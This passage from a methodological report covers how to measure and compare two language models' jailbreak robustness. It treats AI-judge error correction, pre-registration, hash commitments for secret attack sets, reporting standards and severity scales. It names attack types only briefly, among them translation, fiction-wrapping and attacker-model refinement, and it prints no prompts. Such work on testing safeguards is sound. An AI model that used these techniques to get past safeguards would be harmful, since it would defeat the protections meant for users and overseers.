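Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many AI verdicts. Testers measure how far the judge's rate is from the human rate on a random sample, then adjust the judge's rate on the full test by that amount, without estimating the two error rates. Suppose people label 500 of the candidate's responses and find 24 breaks (4.8%), while the judge counts 36 (7.2%). The judge is 2.4 points too high on this sample, so its overall rate of 7% becomes 4.6%.

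A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. At a weight of zero, the estimate is the rate from the human labels alone. This weighting makes PPI++ more stable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge is bad. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if breaks are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, while the older Rogan-Gladen correction needs only the judge's error rates to be the same in both. Prediction-powered inference is therefore usually the better choice when testers can label a random sample of each model's own responses. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more suitable when testers deliberately include extra breaks in the labelled set.

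Neither method can make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of the true 4.8, and three of the four 95% intervals missed the true value.

### Certifying a rate below a limit

For the most dangerous requests, a developer may want to show that a model's break rate is below an absolute limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt the test for an imperfect judge. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, the underlying estimate is the Rogan-Gladen correction. The test changes the limit instead of the observed rate:

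1. Convert the limit on the true rate into the rate that the judge would report at that limit. With a limit of 5% and error rates of 90% and 1%, this is 0.9 × 5% + 0.01 × 95%, or 5.45%.
2. Calculate the standard error at that point, including the uncertainty from the human labels. With 2,000 attacks and the 840 labels above, it is 0.65 points.
3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors, which gives 4.38%.
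4. Certify the model only if the observed rate is below that figure.

The model would pass with at most 87 responses counted as breaks. If the testers knew the judge's error rates exactly, they could allow 92. Feng, Shen and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap", and labelling more responses narrows it.

In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their own method, which they defend as a way to see how good the judge is and whether a better one would help. However, their main simulation used a limit of 25%, and they warn that the normal approximations behind the test may be less accurate when failures are rare. The method therefore still needs checking at the low failure rates of well-defended models.

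### From 96% to 2.7%

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the translation attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by a list of refusal phrases, 62.7% by a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% by an AI judge. Of the eight techniques tested, it ranked first under the phrase list and the classifier, and last under the AI judge.

None of the three judges is consistently the strictest. For a technique that wraps requests in fiction, the classifier found a break rate of 0%, while the AI judge found 37.3%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that such disagreement doesn't reveal which judge is wrong. Some of it comes from different success criteria, which are part of the estimand, and only human labels under a stated criterion can separate those differences from judge error.

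Changing the judge also changed comparisons between models. One technique uses an attacker model to refine each prompt over several rounds. Under the classifier, it broke Llama 2 on 30 of 50 requests and Vicuna on 22, a gap that chance could explain. Under the AI judge, it broke Llama 2 on 4 and Vicuna on 17, which would make Llama 2 clearly more robust.

### When the judge's version changes

A developer might test the reference model in spring and the candidate in autumn, using a judge with the same name both times. If the judge's provider updated it between the tests, the two rates come from different versions of the judge.

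Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of several AI judges score the same research proposals. The new version was sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, scores became stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and 33% of proposals crossed the decision threshold. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score. These figures may not carry over to jailbroken responses, which are a different kind of text, but a far smaller shift could create or hide a 2-point difference.

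Jailbreak testers can avoid the problem by saving every response and running one version of the judge on both models' responses. This needs no new attacks, and the human labels remain valid because they describe the responses. Testers who have to change judges partway through can first compare the two versions on a small set of labelled examples. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls. But in the GPT test, only 12.5% of verdicts changed in their 48 audit examples, compared with 33% in the larger set, so a small audit can badly underestimate the effect.

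### People disagree too

The corrections all treat human labels as the truth, but critics can object that people also disagree about what counts as a break. Lee and colleagues assume that testers have resolved any disagreement by a rule set in advance. Feng, Shen and colleagues list human disagreement as a limitation of their method. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers checked 90 of the outside labellers' verdicts and agreed with 95% of them. When only 5% of attacks succeed, a 5% error rate could still produce as many false breaks as real ones.

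The objection is a reason to improve the labels, but it doesn't justify trusting the uncorrected judge, because testers can check the judge only against human labels. Human errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the models. To reduce this risk, testers can mix the two models' responses together, hide which model wrote each one, and have two people label every response, with a third to settle disagreements. Labellers may still recognise a model by its style, so testers should also check whether labellers agree less often on one model's responses than on the other's.

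Adding labellers won't settle disputes that arise because the success criterion is vague. Testers can instead check whether the disputed responses could change the verdict. Suppose each model gives 2,000 responses, and labellers agree that 80 from each are breaks but disagree about another 10 from the reference model and 12 from the candidate. Counting all of the candidate's disputed responses as breaks, and none of the reference's, gives a difference of 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 points. The disagreement would hardly matter with a 3-point margin but could decide the result with a 0.5-point margin.

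## What to register before testing and report afterwards

Testers who have seen their results can often find a plausible reason to change the analysis. In the invented comparison, the clustered 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so the testers could show neither that the candidate is less robust nor that it is non-inferior within 3 points. A developer who wanted the candidate to pass could drop the technique with the 20-point gap, arguing that few real attackers use it, and switch to a 90% interval. The upper limit would then fall to 2.8 points, below the 3-point margin. A critic could drop the two techniques on which the candidate did best, arguing that they are out of date. The 95% interval would then run from 0.1 to 5.7 points, and the candidate would count as significantly less robust.

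Pre-registration lets readers spot both moves. Before seeing any results, the testers write down how they will run and analyse the test, and file the plan in a public registry that records the date. Leading medical journals have required this of clinical trials since 2005. People can still argue for dropping a technique afterwards, but readers will know that the argument came after the results.

### Choices to settle in advance

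A plan is specific enough if two people who followed it separately would reach the same verdict from the same data. "We will compare the models' robustness with appropriate statistics" is too vague. A usable plan states the margin, the reason for it, and which interval the testers will compare with the margin, because a candidate can pass with a 90% interval but fail with a 95% interval.

The plan also has to name one main comparison. A test of two models can produce a one-shot rate, a best-of-five rate and separate rates for five harm categories. Testers who haven't chosen one in advance can present whichever suits them as the main result.

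Exclusion rules are safe if people can apply them without knowing which model did worse. For example, the testers could drop any technique that breaks an unprotected model on fewer than 10% of requests. They could also resend failed calls up to three times and, if the calls still fail, remove the attack from both models' results. "We will exclude unrealistic techniques" is not safe, because someone has to decide what is unrealistic and may have already seen the models' results.

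The testers should register the judge's exact version and instructions, the score that counts as a break, and the number of responses that people will check. They should also register a stopping rule that gives the number of techniques and any interim checks. Without one, a developer can keep adding techniques until the candidate passes.

Registering a measure doesn't make it a sensible one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine testers who define undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could register this precise definition and follow it perfectly, but the result wouldn't measure safety.

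Developers can also run a test privately before they register it. A candidate that is exactly 3 points worse than the reference model has a 2.5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test at a 3-point margin under the 95% rule. If its developer runs ten such tests with fresh attacks and publishes only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 22%. An outside tester who holds the attacks can prevent this. A registry that lists every planned test also helps, since readers can then ask about the ones that never led to a report.

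### Committing to a secret attack set

Publishing the attacks in the plan would let developers train against them and give attackers a ready-made collection. But if the attacks stay secret, readers can't tell whether the testers changed them partway through. Testers can solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the attack file, a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to construct another file with the same hash.

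The testers would commit to the attacks like this:

1. Put every attack, with its settings, into one file.
2. Add a long random string to the file.
3. Calculate the hash and publish it in the registered plan.
4. Run the test.
5. Give the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

The random string stops people from guessing the file's contents and confirming the guess with the hash. Many requests come from public collections such as HarmBench, so without it someone could build a likely version of the file, hash it and check whether the hashes match.

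If the testers hash the whole file at once, the auditor has to see all of it to check the hash. To reveal only some attacks, the testers can use a Merkle tree. They give each attack its own random string and hash the two together, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains, which they publish. To prove that one of 5,000 attacks was in the original set, they reveal that attack, its random string and at most 13 other hashes. If they had altered 5% of the attacks, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one altered attack.

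A hash doesn't show that the testers chose the attacks fairly. To address this, they can publish the hash of a whole catalogue of techniques, then select from it using a public random number released later, such as one from NIST's Randomness Beacon, which issues a new number every minute. If software generates the attacks, testers can instead commit to the program and its settings. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, lists reproducible attack code among the priorities for its jailbreak benchmark, so that others can regenerate and check the attacks.

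The other option is to deposit the attacks with a third party, such as a government institute. This requires more trust than a hash, but the third party can also check whether the requests are harmful and the techniques are distinct. NIST has a related program for testing ordinary abilities. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it has begun testing models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

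Neither method keeps the attacks secret from a developer whose servers receive them, so the developer can record them and may train against them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, but the services under test still receive them. The testers should therefore run both models at about the same time and draw new attacks for any later comparison.

### A report on a larger run

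Suppose the testers from the invented comparison run a larger test. They register a plan, pick 100 techniques at random from a catalogue and apply each to its own 50 requests. The resulting 5,000 attacks go to both models. Their report could fit into one table:

| Item | Entry for the new run | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The candidate is non-inferior to the reference model | A non-significant difference means equal robustness |
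| Estimand | Chance that one try gets useful help, from the bare models at default settings, for techniques like those in the catalogue and requests like those tested | A result for single tries also holds for attackers who retry |
| Margin and reason | 3 points: the company expects 10,000 attempts a month and accepts at most 300 extra breaks | Any loss that passes the test must be harmless |
| Techniques and requests | 100 techniques, 50 requests each | 5,000 attacks are 5,000 independent pieces of evidence |
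| Power | 80% if the candidate is truly 1 point worse | A candidate that fails the test must be worse by the margin |
| Attacker budget | One message per attack; up to an hour of preparation per technique, using a third model only | A model that attackers worked harder on is weaker |
| Judge error | Reference: catches 92% of breaks, flags 1% of other responses. Candidate: 92% and 3% | The judge's mistakes are breaks |
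| Result | Rates of 4.9% and 5.8%; difference 0.9 points; clustered 95% interval −0.4 to 2.3 | The observed gap would be the same with other techniques |
| Multiplicity | One main test; five harm categories with Holm's correction, smallest p-value 0.02, none significant | A chance gap in one category is a specific weakness |
| Deviations | A fault sent 50 attacks to the candidate with wrong settings, so the testers reran them on both models; using the original responses moves the upper limit to 2.4 | The published analysis is exactly the planned one |
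| Verdict | Non-inferior within 3 points for single tries; undecided whether the candidate is less robust | The models are equally hard to jailbreak in every way |

The power figure depends on how much the gap between the two models varies across techniques. With 50 requests per technique, the earlier results suggest a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so 100 techniques give a standard error of 0.65. Uncertainty about breaks that the judge misses raises the standard error to 0.71. If the candidate is truly 1 point worse, it lies 2 points inside the margin, which is the 2.8 standard errors needed for 80% power.

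Listing only the number of requests can make a result look more precise than it is. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, which is excellent coverage, but used only four families of automated attack. If the gap between the two models varied across families as much as it did in the invented comparison, the 95% interval for attacks in general would extend nearly 9 points on either side of the estimate. The study reports the number of attack families as well as the number of requests, so readers can see this limit.

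The budget entry should also state which model the attacks were developed on. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the model under test, from transfer attacks, developed on another model. In the new run, the testers developed every technique on a third model so that neither of the two models being compared would face direct attacks.

The judge had the largest effect on the result. It flagged 273 of the reference model's responses and 410 of the candidate's as breaks. People read all 683 and confirmed 226 and 268 of them, respectively. They also read 1,000 random unflagged responses from each model and found four missed breaks for the reference and five for the candidate. Scaling these up to all the unflagged responses adds about 19 and 23 breaks, for totals of 245 and 291. Using the judge's labels alone, the difference would have been 2.7 percentage points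 with an upper limit of about 4, and the candidate would have failed.

Checking flagged responses matters more when breaks are rarer. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of submitted findings are correct. A checker accepts 90% of the correct findings and 1% of the incorrect ones, so only 48% of the findings it accepts are correct.

The verdict's "undecided whether the candidate is less robust" is as important as its "non-inferior". The interval includes zero, so the candidate could be slightly more robust than the reference model or as much as 2.3 points less robust. The whole interval also lies between −3 and 3, which makes the models equivalent within 3 points on this rate. A press release that shortened this to "just as safe" would leave out the margin, the use of single tries and the type of technique.

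### What a report can leave out

At a minimum, a report should include every item in the table except the power calculation, along with the exact version of each model and the dates of testing. Testers need the power calculation to plan the test, but once they have results, the interval shows how much the data can rule out. A critic who claims only that the candidate is less robust can leave out the margin, but then can't claim that the loss is large enough to matter.

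Other items make a report more useful or easier to check, but a comparison can be believable without them:

| Desirable item | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Outcome of every attack on both models, with code names for the techniques | An arithmetical mistake is a finding |
| Results for a control model known to be slightly weaker | Two models are alike because the attacks couldn't separate any models |
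| Refusals of harmless requests | A model that refuses more of everything recognises harm better |
| Rates for several numbers of tries | The order of the models after one try lasts however long attackers persist |
| A repeat by testers with no stake in the outcome | One team's way of setting up the attacks doesn't matter |

The list of individual outcomes is the most valuable of these because readers can use it to recalculate almost everything else. They can pair the results, group them by technique, try other exclusions and test a different margin. Each entry needs only a code for the technique, a code for the request and one outcome per model, so the list doesn't have to include any harmful prompts.

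Testers should also write their analysis code before the test and try it on made-up results. This reveals gaps in the plan, such as a missing rule for techniques that produce no valid responses. They can publish the code's hash with the hash of the attacks.

### Existing standards

The best model for such a report comes from medicine. In 2012, Gilda Piaggio and colleagues published an extension of CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, to cover non-inferiority and equivalence trials. The extension requires researchers to state and justify the margin, base the sample size on it, and interpret the confidence interval against it. They must also say whether the reference treatment resembles the one used in the trials that established its effect.

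Those requirements apply almost unchanged to jailbreak comparisons, but jailbreak comparisons also have problems that drug trials don't. The extension has no entry for the number of techniques, the number of tries or what an attacker knows about the model. It also doesn't require the judge's error rates to be reported separately for each model, though the judge's accuracy may vary with a model's style. Jailbreak testers would also need to borrow from a separate CONSORT extension for trials that randomise whole groups, such as hospitals.

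NIST's closest document is AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for evaluating language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results, but it applies only to automated benchmarks, not to contests or human red-teamers.

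Much of the NIST AI 800-2 draft would still improve jailbreak reports. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes practices for quantifying uncertainty, publishing results for individual test items and qualifying claims. The draft also distinguishes the randomness of a model's responses from the variation between test items. It focuses on what models can do, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. Good practice for measuring one model's abilities doesn't determine how much robustness a company should accept losing when it switches to another model.

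The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add reporting on worst cases and the severity of failures, because an average counts all failures equally. They also recommended running each task several times to show whether a model always fails on the same tasks, since developers can fix failures that recur.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published best practices in July. They exclude red-team testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, so they do not cover a jailbreak comparison, which involves both.

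STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that developers release with new models. It focuses on tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Developers have to explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities and how they interpreted the results. Reporting these details helps prepare them to describe an estimand. But STREAM is mainly for assessing how dangerous one model's abilities are, not whether its safeguards are weaker than another model's, so it doesn't include a non-inferiority margin or a comparison of judge errors between models.

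A fifth proposal, made in November 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is to rate jailbreaks by severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, and likens the rating to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software vulnerabilities. Such a rating describes one jailbreak and doesn't count failed attempts, so it can't show how often a model breaks. If people report ten severe jailbreaks of one model and two of another, the first may have attracted more attackers.

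### Wording a comparison in a system card

Developers often present these results in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. The usual phrases for comparing models sound alike but need different evidence:

| Wording | What the data have to show |
|---|---|
| "More robust than its predecessor" | The whole interval for the difference lies below zero |
| "No less robust than its predecessor" | The upper limit lies below a margin fixed in advance |
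| "Comparable to" or "on par with" | The whole interval lies within the margin in both directions |
| "Not significantly different from" | Only that the interval includes zero |
| "The most robust model we tested" | A clear lead over every other model under the same attacks |

Based on the larger run, the candidate's developer could write "no less robust", provided the sentence also gives the 3-point margin and limits the claim to single attempts. The results would not support "more robust" from the developer or "less robust" from a critic.

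A description of a model's safeguards can give a reason to expect more resistance to jailbreaks, but only a test can measure how much more. In a post on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that it gave the model's cybersecurity filters a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, meaning that they block more requests that are probably harmless to catch more harmful ones. How much this increases resistance depends on whether attackers can disguise harmful requests well enough to get past the larger margin.

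Independent testers can overstate results as easily as developers can. The summary of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", which some readers will take to mean nobody can break them. Writing "no universal jailbreak in 1,500 combinations" would take only a few more words and would show the limits of the finding.

### Cost, leaks and changing models

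The larger run is a lot of work. If each technique takes an hour to prepare, the testers need 100 hours before they send anything. People also have to read about 2,700 responses, which adds 180 hours if two people spend two minutes each on every response. An academic group or a small security firm may not have the staff time for this.

Most of the items in the report take only the time needed to write them down. Most of the expense comes from testing many techniques and from the human checks, and testers with small budgets can limit their claim to the techniques they tested. A small test with an honest interval and the verdict "undecided" is also useful, because others can add their results to it. Expense is a much weaker excuse for a developer that is about to release a model to millions of people.

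Leaks matter more for requests about weapons, where even the wording of a request can contain dangerous information. The minimum report avoids this by describing the requests by type and leaving out the attacks. Results for each technique can still help attackers if they show that a well-known method works. Testers can give the techniques code names and withhold the key until the developer has fixed the weakness.

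Secrecy makes it harder for readers to check the quality of the attacks, so someone independent has to review them. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member developers have shared collections of jailbreaks through a confidential system. This helps them fix weaknesses, but members of an industry group aren't independent judges of a comparison between their own products. Sharing also makes the attacks unsuitable for later tests, since every member can train against them.

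The third practical objection is that the model or the service around it may have changed by the time the report appears. Anthropic notes that Fable 5's filters might change in response to feedback or lessons from real use. A comparison made in March may therefore not describe the product people use in June.

Testers can check for this shortly before publication by resending some of the attacks. If they resend 1,000 to the candidate and 6% of the outcomes flip between break and no break, the standard error of the change in the rate is about 0.8 points. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 2.2 points on those attacks. If the rate has changed, the original report is still correct about the version it names, but it shouldn't be used to choose between current products. This objection matters little for a developer comparing two models before release, since it can keep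 both versions unchanged.

### When one jailbreak is enough

The strongest objection is that one jailbreak can matter more than any difference in rates. If a candidate passes with an interval of −0.4 to 2.3 points, but one attacker gets it to give expert help with a nerve agent, the company shouldn't rely on the interval to justify releasing it. Showing that a model can fail in this way takes one verified example and doesn't require a sample size or margin.

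Anthropic's post on Fable 5 includes a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that makes such a judgement more systematic. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different targets or tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Raters can raise the calculated level if it seems to understate the risk, but they can't lower it.

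Averaging these levels can understate how serious a model's jailbreaks are. A model with one jailbreak at level 4 and one at level 0 has the same mean as a model with two at level 2. But Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. If each step means five times, the level 4 jailbreak is about twelve times as serious as the two level 2 jailbreaks combined. A report should therefore list the number of jailbreaks at each level, or at least the level of the worst one, instead of a mean.

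Ratings from different dates may not be comparable either. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak rates CJS-0. If testers rated the reference model's jailbreaks last year and the candidate's this year, the candidate could look safer only because other tools had improved. One group of raters should score both sets, judging severity by the tools available on a single date.

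Naming the raters in the registered plan would also prevent some disputes over how severe the findings are. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Drawing on that experience, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen, but they dispute the severity of the findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

A severe jailbreak of the candidate doesn't show that it is less robust than the reference model, because the same jailbreak might work on both, or the reference might have an equally severe weakness that nobody has looked for. To compare the models, testers have to try the jailbreak on the reference and then search it for others with as much effort as they spent on the candidate. If both models have severe weaknesses, the company has a reason to fix both, and the difference between their jailbreak rates is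 no reason to keep using the reference model.

The registered plan can include a rule for severe findings. For example, if anyone finds a jailbreak at CJS-3 or above, the testers tell the developer at once, still count the jailbreak, and finish the test on an unpatched copy of the model. The developer can then protect users without waiting for the results, and the comparison still applies to the two original models.
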